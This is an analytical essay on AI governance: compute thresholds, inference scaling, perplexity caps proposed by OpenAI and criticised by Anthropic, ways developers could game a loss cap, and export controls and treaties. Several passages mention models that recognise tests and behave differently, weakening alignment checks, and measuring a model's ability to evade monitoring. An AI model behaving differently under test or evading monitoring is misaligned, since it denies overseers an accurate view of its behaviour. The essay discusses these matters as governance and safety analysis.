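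Suppose a developer has enough chips to run a million copies of a new model. If the model needs a hundred times as much computation per task, the same chips can run only 10,000 copies at full speed, or all million at a hundredth of the speed. At that slower speed, a model that would have worked 50 times as fast as a person would work half as fast as one. Either way, the model can do only 1% as much work on the day it is finished, which gives society more time to adjust.

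Stolen weights also become less valuable, because the thief still has to pay for inference. If a task cost $1 before and now costs $100, a criminal with $1 million can run 10,000 tasks instead of a million. That would make many kinds of mass fraud unprofitable. The higher cost would hardly affect someone who wants help with one biological weapon. Ord warns that this kind of misuse could become easier, since weaker models could reach the necessary level of capability by thinking for longer.

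Open-weight models that need a lot of inference to perform well are also less useful to ordinary users and spread dangerous abilities less widely, again except where a few compute-heavy answers are enough.

Data centres become harder to use as a point of control. A large training run works best with all its chips in one place, but a company can spread inference over many smaller sites, so governments would learn less by watching the largest data centres. Ord also expects chip export controls and rules that make cloud companies identify their customers to become less effective.

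Extra inference weakens training thresholds most directly. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times the usual inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. He cites an estimate that ten times the inference is worth 3 to 10 times the pretraining. Four tenfold increases would then be worth between 81 and 10,000 times the pretraining, so a thousandfold gain is plausible if performance keeps rising, but current methods tend to reach a plateau. An answer that normally costs one cent would also cost $100, which somebody might pay to find a flaw in a bank's software but not to answer customers' emails.

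Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, puts the training of DeepSeek's R1 at about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold. R1 still matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

Regulators can correct for some of this. The code of practice for the EU Act already requires developers to take inference into account when they assess a model. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers also declare the largest reasoning budget they allow and test for dangerous abilities at that budget. This would work for models that run on the developer's servers. Nobody can enforce a budget on an open-weight model, so its developer could only describe the risk in the model's documentation.

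Ord also considers a lower threshold, such as 10^24, for models trained to reason at length. That would have covered R1, but regulators would have to decide which models count as reasoning models, and compute thresholds are appealing partly because they avoid such arguments.

### More computation inside training

A developer can also have a model reason at great length to produce better training data for the next one. This might only restart ordinary scaling. Ord is more concerned about a cycle in which the next model learns to give the improved answers without the long reasoning, and the developer then repeats the process.

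AlphaGo Zero, like AlphaZero after it, learned through a cycle of this kind, with search in place of long reasoning. After 72 hours of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it was rated 5,185 with search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional.

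If language models could improve in the same way, each round might be much faster than a new pretraining run. Ord is unsure whether they can. The method could plateau early or work only in fields with checkable answers. As of October 2025, he knew of no lab that had made it work for language models.

A compute threshold would count this work, because the EU total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. But Ord points out that the EU's rules for such models apply only when a developer places the model on the EU market, so a company could go through many rounds internally without the public or the regulator knowing how capable its best model had become. He therefore suggests requiring companies to disclose their systems' current abilities and their plans for improving them. California goes some way towards this by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal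 use of their models and send summaries to the state.

Part of Ord's analysis is out of date. His deployment scenario assumed that pretrained models would improve slowly, but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly in 2026. Developers are now scaling pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference together. That makes training compute more informative than it would be in his scenario, though better methods separately make it less informative.

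### How a threshold ages

The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, but a threshold stays fixed. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The table also shows the older estimate of about threefold. The last column starts from Heim and Koessler's $70 million and uses their figure that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years.

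| Years from now | Compute at a threefold gain | Compute at a sixfold gain | Cost at a sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | $70 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $8 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $120,000 |

At the sixfold rate, an ability that now takes enough compute to reach California's threshold would fall below the EU's lower threshold in about 15 months. The rate is very uncertain, but even at the slower rate this would take only a little over two years.

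Heim and Koessler explain that whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its aim. It has to fall to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, but rise to catch the most advanced models of the day. With efficiency improving sixfold and the largest training runs growing fourfold each year, a threshold that starts at 10^25 should be at 2.8 × 10^23 after two years for the first aim and at 1.6 × 10^26 for the second. The EU Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests the second aim, yet people mostly worry about absolute abilities such as helping to make a weapon. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

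Rules based on computing power are already ageing, as Anthropic's recent models show. On Kaplan's figures, most of those released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models set benchmark records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the count includes reinforcement learning and that in many cases it was considerably below 10^26.

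Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, thinks Mythos and Fable probably do. If so, Anthropic remains subject to SB 53 because of those models, but the duty to publish information about each model above the threshold would not apply to its smaller ones. A competitor that made only models below the threshold would not be subject to the law.

The EU's threshold probably still covers many of them. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison 2025). At Heim and Koessler's prices, $30 million buys about 4 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold but below California's.

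The trend also matters for international agreements, many of which would rely on inspectors watching large groups of chips. If each high-end chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 chips, and one of 2.8 × 10^24 needs about 800. A group of 800 chips could be hidden in many places. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

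backslashN calls Kaplan's figure really bad news for such agreements. Nesov answers that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. If a model like Fable first took 3 × 10^26 operations and new methods are three times as efficient, it would still take 10^26. That is a reasonable reply for the next year or so, but the same methods will keep improving.

### Which routes would cross the line

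Governments designed these thresholds for larger language models, and the largest ones still cross them. Reasoning models cross them too if the developer does enough training, although R1 did not. Adding symbolic tools makes little difference to whether a system crosses them, because a proof checker needs almost no computation compared with the language model that uses it.

Most world models are far below the threshold of 10^25 operations. By the rule that training takes 6 × parameters × tokens operations, a model with 8 billion parameters, the size of RoboJEPA's largest predictor, would have to process about 200 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, around 150 times as many as Chinchilla did. LeWorldModel, with 15 million parameters, is nowhere near it.

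Regulators could set a separate, lower compute threshold for world models. The 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences and 10^26 for others. Heim and Koessler say a separate threshold makes sense only if compute predicts risk in that field and few developers would exceed it. RoboJEPA's scaling law offers some support for the first condition, though it links compute to performance, not to risk. The second condition is harder to meet because small groups can already train world models.

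The legal definitions could also exclude world models of any size. The Commission's guidelines identify general-purpose models mainly by whether they can generate language, or images and video from text. A JEPA that predicts codes and controls a robot generates none of these. Safety rules for the finished robot would still apply, whatever the size of its model.

For systems that learn from simulated experience, the measured computation depends on which operations regulators count. Suppose a system runs its network 1,000 times to choose each move, then trains on that position once, which takes about three times as much computation as a single run. Only about 0.3% of the computation goes into changing the weights. If the whole project used 10^26 operations, a regulator who counted only the weight updates would record 3 × 10^23. The EU's inclusion of synthetic data suggests that simulated games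 should count, but lawmakers wrote that passage with language models in mind. It also counts only computation used before deployment, so it would miss what a system uses to keep learning afterward. A system that learned in the real world could need much less computation, because its progress would depend on how quickly it could act.

If Byrnes is right, the compute thresholds would not cover brain-like AI. His upper guess of 2 × 10^22 operations is 500 times below the EU threshold and 5,000 times below California's. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover every model the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Whole-brain emulation might involve no training, because researchers would copy the connections from a scanned brain. Its training compute could therefore be close to zero even if running the emulation took an enormous computer.

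Automated research creates a different gap, because thresholds apply to one model at a time. A laboratory could spend 10^27 operations on 10,000 experiments that average 10^23 each, then train the best design with 10^24. The project would have used ten times California's threshold without any single model reaching the EU's lower threshold.

### A first filter, or rules for companies

Sara Hooker, who led the research laboratory Cohere For AI, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for rules to rely on a fixed compute threshold. Hooker predicted that such thresholds would soon be out of date.

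Heim and Koessler reply that this misunderstands the purpose of thresholds. They want to use compute only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests of a model's abilities should then determine which safeguards it needs. Other laws work the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires online platforms to assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU, although some popular platforms are harmless. Heim and Koessler also think most AI rules, such as those on discrimination or copyright, should not depend on compute at all.

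Their reply works well for harmless models above the compute threshold, since later tests can clear them, but less well for dangerous models below it, which never reach those tests. Better methods, longer reasoning and several of the other routes would produce such models. The Commission can designate a smaller model, but only if it knows the model exists. Heim and Koessler expected compute to become a less useful proxy gradually, which still seems right for language models, but they did not plan for a method that suddenly needs thousands of times less compute.

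Another option is to regulate the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. A company-wide rule would cover the laboratory with 10,000 small experiments. It could also cover models before release, experiments that never become products and any new design the company switches to. Ord thinks the problem of secret internal models strengthens the case for regulating companies.

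The $500 million revenue test in California and New York suits companies that sell language models. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have each raised about $1 billion but have little or nothing to sell, so a revenue test would miss them for years. A low enough spending test could cover them. If Ineffable spent its $1.1 billion evenly over three years, it would exceed a threshold of $100 million a year but not one of $500 million.

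Company-based rules can't catch a small group that needs little money and few chips. If ten chips were enough to train a human-level system, the group could spend less than an ordinary software start-up, and a rule broad enough to include it would also cover a large part of the world's computer science departments.

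## Limits on how capable models may become

A limit on what a model can do does not go out of date when methods become more efficient, as a limit on training computation does. In November 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each called for this kind of limit. OpenAI would base it on how well a model predicts text, while Anthropic is more concerned with how much AI helps to build its own successors. Each approach suits some routes to human-level AI but not others.

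### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve partly to propose limits based on it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, which starts from the premise that surprising new abilities mainly come from progress on compression. Pachocki expects more such abilities when OpenAI's log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He doesn't know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them yet. He also expects models to notice more often that they are being tested, and the main methods of checking their alignment to work less well.

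Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Then they would set the next limit. Pachocki has not given a figure for the first limit. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, who defended the idea online, said that it was not yet a specific proposal.

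There may be little time to work out the details. OpenAI's loss would take about 11 months to fall from 0.70 to 0.68 at the rate Cotra and Denain measured for the years before 2026, but about seven weeks at the rate since February 2026.

Loss has some advantages as a trigger. It falls when developers find better data or methods, so it reflects progress that a compute threshold misses. Before paying to train a model, a developer can also use smaller training runs to forecast whether its loss would cross the limit. If Pachocki's premise is right, a falling loss also gives warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

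OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed on 30 November, proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports Altman and Brockman's argument that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

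Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, describes capability limits that rise with developers' confidence as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, but such limits will restrain developers only if somebody else judges whether their confidence is justified.

A limit on how far AI may exceed human ability could in principle apply to any kind of AI. However, the essay points to perplexity as a measure of progress, and no perplexity value corresponds to human ability. Developers would need other tests to decide which values indicate that a model is too far above human ability.

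### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it ignores everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
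| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The index is an internal version of Epoch AI's public index, with many private tests added. According to the online reference entry *Epoch AI*, scores on the two are not directly comparable. This doesn't affect Kaplan's comparison, which uses the same scale for every model.

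According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan also objects that companies could respond to a limit by making a model's loss look worse while barely reducing its real ability. They would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (tasks with a way of scoring them) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A cap on pretraining alone could therefore slow progress and still make the resulting models more dangerous.

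Pachocki had anticipated part of this, acknowledging in his essay that loss misses advances outside pretraining. His phrase "other measurements" leaves room to cover them. Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against basing a limit only on loss, but a weaker one against including loss among several measures.

### How much a cap would slow progress

OpenAI's flat years already showed that models can improve a great deal while their loss barely moves. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast this happens. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted the formula

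score = a + b × loss + c × release date

to their scores on Epoch AI's public index. The loss is that of the underlying pretrained model. The number c is how many points a year scores would rise if the loss stayed the same. It came out at 6.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models were improving by 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52% of the progress would continue under a cap (35% to 75%).

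If developers kept to a cap for two years, the best score would rise by 13.8 points instead of 26.6. The cap would delay progress by just under a year, or by six to sixteen months across Ivanov's range.

Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies would probably move staff and chips from pretraining to work the cap didn't restrict, so scores at a fixed loss might rise faster than before.

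But a cap could also have a larger effect than he estimates. Developers of open-weight models can train on the answers of stronger closed models. If those closed models had improved through better pretraining, some of the 6.9 points came from pretraining at another company. Reinforcement learning might also stop producing gains if pretraining never improves. "At most" is therefore too strong, and half is better treated as a central estimate with a lot of uncertainty on both sides.

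The sample is also small. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on his machine. Using models from only one company could change the result considerably, though 52% always stayed within the error bars. He is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models, especially if a cap left reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) raise the more serious possibility that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Those researchers could then build even smarter systems without breaking the cap.

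Larsen and colleagues also worry about what would happen when the cap ended. During the cap, companies would keep finding better pretraining methods that they weren't allowed to use on their largest models. If efficiency improved sixfold during a year under the cap, the first company to leave the agreement could use the whole gain in one training run, and so could anyone who had stolen the methods. They still support a cap because they think the benefit of the extra time is likely to outweigh the drawbacks of the later catch-up. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

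### Comparing companies and catching cheats

Loss, the average error per token, depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses cannot be compared directly. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss, so a limit on loss that ignored this difference would stop Anthropic first.

The companies can easily fix this by dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, notes that the result also depends on the text, and each company currently uses its own code. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could quite easily compile a shared test text.

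A shared text would have to be varied, because a cap would give developers an incentive to raise their loss on it. They might leave the kinds of text it contained out of their training data, whereas developers who want a low loss are tempted to train on the test. The weaker agreement between Ivanov's single datasets is another reason not to rely on one source such as code.

Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite on any test that includes one, even though it could be extremely capable.

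An auditor would notice that, but a company could do something less obvious. Suppose a harmless symbol, such as a certain kind of line break, makes up 1% of the tokens in the test, and the model predicts it almost perfectly. If the company then trained the model to give the symbol a probability of 0.0001, the loss on each occurrence would be 9.2, and the average loss would rise by about 0.09, enough to hide seven months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate. Ordinary software could put the line breaks back whenever someone used the model.

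Auditors would therefore have to read the training code and inspect the data. Larsen and colleagues suggest also giving the model a little extra training to see whether an ability the company had hidden comes back. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to cheat on than most other measures. This seems right for accidental distortion, but a company that wanted to get around a cap it had agreed to would have many ways to try.

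The auditors would also need access to unreleased models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the curve Anthropic published ends with three such models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. A limit that applied only at release would come too late for models like these, which can already help with research inside the company.

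### Systems that do not predict text

A limit on how well a model may predict text has no clear meaning for several of the other routes. A JEPA world model also has a prediction error, but that error is zero if the model has collapsed and represents every input the same way. If regulators set a minimum for this error, as they might for a language model's loss, a collapsed model would break the rule even though it is useless.

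There may be nothing to measure in a system that learns only from experience. Ineffable Intelligence plans to use no pretraining, so its system might become very capable before it had read any text. A brain-like system could learn to write well, as people do, without calculating a probability for the next token. For a neurosymbolic system, the cap would cover the language model but not what it could achieve with a proof checker.

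A limit on one capability can fail to restrict a stronger system. In Go, a cap on how well a program could predict human moves would have restricted DeepMind's network trained on human games, but not the stronger one that learned by playing against itself.

Pachocki argues that a measure based on perplexity would work however much of the research AI had taken over. That is true as long as automated researchers keep producing better text predictors. If they found a different design, the cap would stop applying when it was most needed, and the cap would also give them a reason to look for one. Larsen and colleagues point out that the definition becomes unclear even with small changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps.

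Regulators could set a separate limit for each kind of system, but they would need to know what level is dangerous for each. OpenAI can make a rough guess for text models because it has measured 13 of them since GPT-3.5 and seen what each could do. Nobody has a comparable record for world models or for systems that learn only from experience.

### Measuring abilities and effects

Capability tests depend much less on the research route. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. If 10% succeed without the model and 40% succeed with it, the model made a large difference, whatever its design. Under some companies' safety frameworks, developers decide in advance which abilities would be intolerable without better safeguards, then test for them.

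These tests measure the danger much more directly than loss does. O'Shei similarly argues for testing what an agent does with the access it receives, since its perplexity can't predict that. But a test covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. A system that keeps learning would also need regular retesting. Loss could signal when to look for new abilities, and tests could then identify them.

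Besides loss, Kaplan wants companies to track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last measure would show an acceleration even if it led away from language models, because it tracks the research rather than the product. But this speedup is very hard to measure. Estimates of how much AI has raised output at Anthropic in 2026 range from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold, and a company could choose the method that gave the lowest figure. The measure would also miss a small group that found a new design without much help from AI.

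### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he outlined a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training runs.

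Anthropic has started with a much shorter wait of 14 days, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

Suppose a new model would let a company do research twice as fast as its old model does, and developing the next model would take 180 days at the faster speed. If the company waited 90 days before using the new model, its staff would use the old one in the meantime and do only 45 days' worth of that work. The next model would then take 225 days instead of 180. Anthropic's 14-day wait would add a week.

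The wait would have a greater effect if research became much faster. If each model helped to build the next, a 90-day wait would limit the chain to about four rounds a year, however quickly the models worked. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26. The rule therefore slows the feedback loop most when the loop is most dangerous, and it gives evaluators a fixed period to examine each model.

This rule doesn't depend on text prediction, so it would still work if the next model had a completely different design. But it assumes that progress comes in separate models, each of which helps to build its successor. A system that learned continually would change every day, so it is unclear when its waiting period would begin. The rule also couldn't stop the sudden jump Byrnes fears, in which a single training run produces superintelligence. And someone would have to define "much stronger", which requires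 a measure of capability such as the ones OpenAI and Anthropic are arguing about.

In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers delays of this general kind to limits on loss, though he would rather cap computing power. He objects to any limit that applies only to the models a company trains, because the company's research continues in the meantime. He also doubts that developers will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to continue. If he is right, the first limit could stay in place for years under Pachocki's milestone, or companies could be tempted to accept a weaker milestone.

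### The White House accord

The main agreement between the companies and the US government sets no limit on capability. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the title, "super intelligence" just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

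1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

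None of these layers depends on how a system learns, so the accord would still be relevant if one of the six companies changed route. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, which are already pursuing other routes, did not sign it.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, although it mentions that laws might follow. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

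The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Altman suggesting that discussing perplexity could help fulfil that promise. Kaplan has said he is eager to work on shared measures. But the accord doesn't require the companies to agree on a measure or a limit, and a company could train a model of any ability without breaking it.

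## Controls on research and preparation for a change of route

The White House accord covers companies that already train the most advanced models. The decisive advance could instead be an idea from people who haven't signed the accord and own few chips. Governments can try to keep such ideas from spreading or ban the search for them. They can also use public money to influence which ideas people look for, and prepare for a change they can't predict.

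### Why ideas are harder to restrict than chips

High-end chips are easier to control than ideas because only a few factories can make them, inspectors can count them, and each chip can be in only one place at a time. The formula for the advantage in GRPO, for example, fits on one line, and any programmer who reads it can implement it. Other researchers may also find the same idea independently.

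Secrecy works best while very few people know the method. If each person has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the method has a 90% chance of staying secret that year when ten people know it, but only a 13% chance when 200 do. Researchers also take what they know to new employers.

Controls on ideas therefore tend to become controls on people. Chinese rules that took effect in September 2026 allow exit restrictions on citizens who break technology-export law in ways that may endanger national security in industry or technology, according to the law firm CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026). Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) reports that in June the United States asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a restriction it later lifted.

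Governments control some know-how. China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts, and in July 2025 it added methods for making lithium-ion batteries, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2025). But a stolen learning algorithm is easier to use than a stolen battery process, because it requires only computers, and perhaps not many, rather than a factory, suppliers and trained workers.

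### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to this catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require companies to get permission to export the other 26, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the main tests. The draft restricts a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions:

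- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first two conditions would not cover a small system built on a new idea. The third could, but only if somebody ranked the system, and public rankings don't include unreleased systems or most robots. A model can also drop out of the top ten without becoming less dangerous.

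The tests for agents measure what a system does, so they depend less on how it learned. One test covers agents that can break a job into at least 20 subtasks and complete at least 90% of them. That is a low bar, because an agent that only just meets it would finish all 20 subtasks 12% of the time if errors are independent and it can't correct them.

The draft does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten, but 荣 expects the draft to have no real effect on it because DeepSeek has published the model's weights. ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, is closed and therefore not exempt.

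China's commerce ministry says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. It also says it wants to ensure "that AI remains under human control", Chan reports. Another motive is to keep valuable technology in China. The Chinese developers of Manus, an AI agent, moved their headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026. If export rules were set out in advance, companies would know whether such a deal was allowed before they signed it.

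The exemption for published work is sensible, because no government can recall a paper that thousands of people have downloaded. But it means the controls mostly protect secrets. Researchers have published many of the central ideas behind today's systems, and if the next one appears in a paper, the draft controls will not stop foreigners from using it.

Officials could close this gap by requiring permission before a method is first published. They would then have to judge its importance before anyone had tried it at scale, when even the transformer's advantage would have been easy to underestimate. The requirement would also burden science heavily, because thousands of scientists can't seek permission for each paper as easily as a few large companies can register each model. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad,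 according to a state-media-affiliated account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

Enforcement also has gaps. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day China published the draft. But an engineer can explain a method on a video call, which leaves no shipment to inspect, and a foreign company with ordinary online access can train its own model on a Chinese model's answers.

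The draft could improve safety only by controlling where technology goes. It might stop foreign criminals from getting a tool for writing malware, but it would not slow the research inside China that produced the tool, or make a system with badly chosen goals any safer there.

### A treaty that would restrict research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, wants to stop the dangerous research itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous AI research until development could proceed without catastrophic risks. People could keep using today's safe applications.

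The ban covers research that advances towards superintelligence and research that "endangers the agreement's verifiability". An example of the second might be a method for training one large model across hundreds of small, hidden sites, which could help developers evade inspectors even if it made no model more capable.

The case for including research in the treaty is strong if one accepts the case for limiting training. If the treaty fixed a maximum size for training runs and efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, then after three years the largest legal run could achieve what had needed 216 times as much computation at the start. The coalition would have to keep lowering the limit or slow the research that was making it less effective.

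Verification is harder for research than for training. Scher and colleagues treat verification as central to the agreement because the parties don't trust each other, and they combine several methods. Inspectors might study hiring, publications and the use of registered chips, but most of what they saw would be ambiguous. For example, if 100 out of 100,000 researchers were doing banned work, a screening method that is right 95% of the time would flag 95 of them along with 4,995 innocent people. Inspectors would have to question about 50 innocent researchers for every offender they found, and they would miss five offenders.

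The ban would also restrict scientific freedom, and how much depends on its wording. A list of forbidden topics would be clear but would miss unforeseen ideas. A general standard such as "advances towards superintelligence" could cover them, but scientists would not know in advance what was legal. Neuroscientists map brains partly to understand disease, and the same maps might help someone build brain-like AI. Byrnes studies how human social instincts work because he thinks safe AI will need them, yet a working account of the brain's rewards would also provide part of what is needed to build the AI he fears.

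Governments would then have to enforce the ban on their own laboratories, knowing that a rival who cheated might gain a decisive lead. Countries outside the coalition could invite researchers to move there. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. Root (2026) uses game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* to argue that accumulating risks could create conditions for rivals to cooperate against the spread of AGI. Even then, the rivals would need a way to detect cheating. So far, the United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Both steps need much less trust than opening laboratories to inspection.

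The treaty looks most workable if the dangerous systems will need large numbers of chips. Inspectors could count the chips, and the research ban would only have to slow the research that weakens the training limit. If Byrnes is right that a few chips are enough, the treaty would depend almost entirely on the research ban, which is the hardest part to verify.

Ethics review is a milder way to control research before anyone knows the result. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* reports that China issued trial rules for AI research in April 2026, building on a system that relies mainly on institutions to review their own projects. Such a review can apply to any route, but it is weak when the institution badly wants the project to succeed.

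### Paying for more than one route

Governments can influence research with money as well as bans. The research organisation RAND argued in *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that the United States should not rely on larger language models alone. AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025) summarises RAND's reasons: the models present wrong answers as certain, repeat memorised material, and make mistakes when simple problems are reworded; good training text is finite; and energy costs are becoming prohibitive. RAND recommended a portfolio that also includes brain-inspired computing and neural networks with physical laws built in.

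The point about memorisation has not held up, since models that only repeated their training text could not have produced the new mathematical proofs of 2026. The limits on data and energy remain. The portfolio argument depends only on some doubt about whether language models will be enough, and on there being neglected alternatives that public money could help.

Those alternatives are less neglected than they were. A billion dollars from a government would roughly double what either AMI Labs or Ineffable Intelligence has raised, but would add little to what the largest companies spend on language models. The best use of public money is probably work that investors avoid because it won't lead to a product for many years, such as recording from whole animal brains.

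A second argument for a portfolio is that China already has one. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a CSET study, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected statements by leading Chinese scientists who doubted that language models alone would reach human level. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed institute in Beijing, likened the country's progress on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the Moon. Huang Tiejun, a founder of another Beijing institute, named three paths: models built from big data, systems that learn by acting in the world, and brain emulation. Hannas and colleagues warned that the West was creating a "monoculture" and might struggle to change course if language models disappointed. They recommended public support for other approaches and closer monitoring of Chinese research through open sources.

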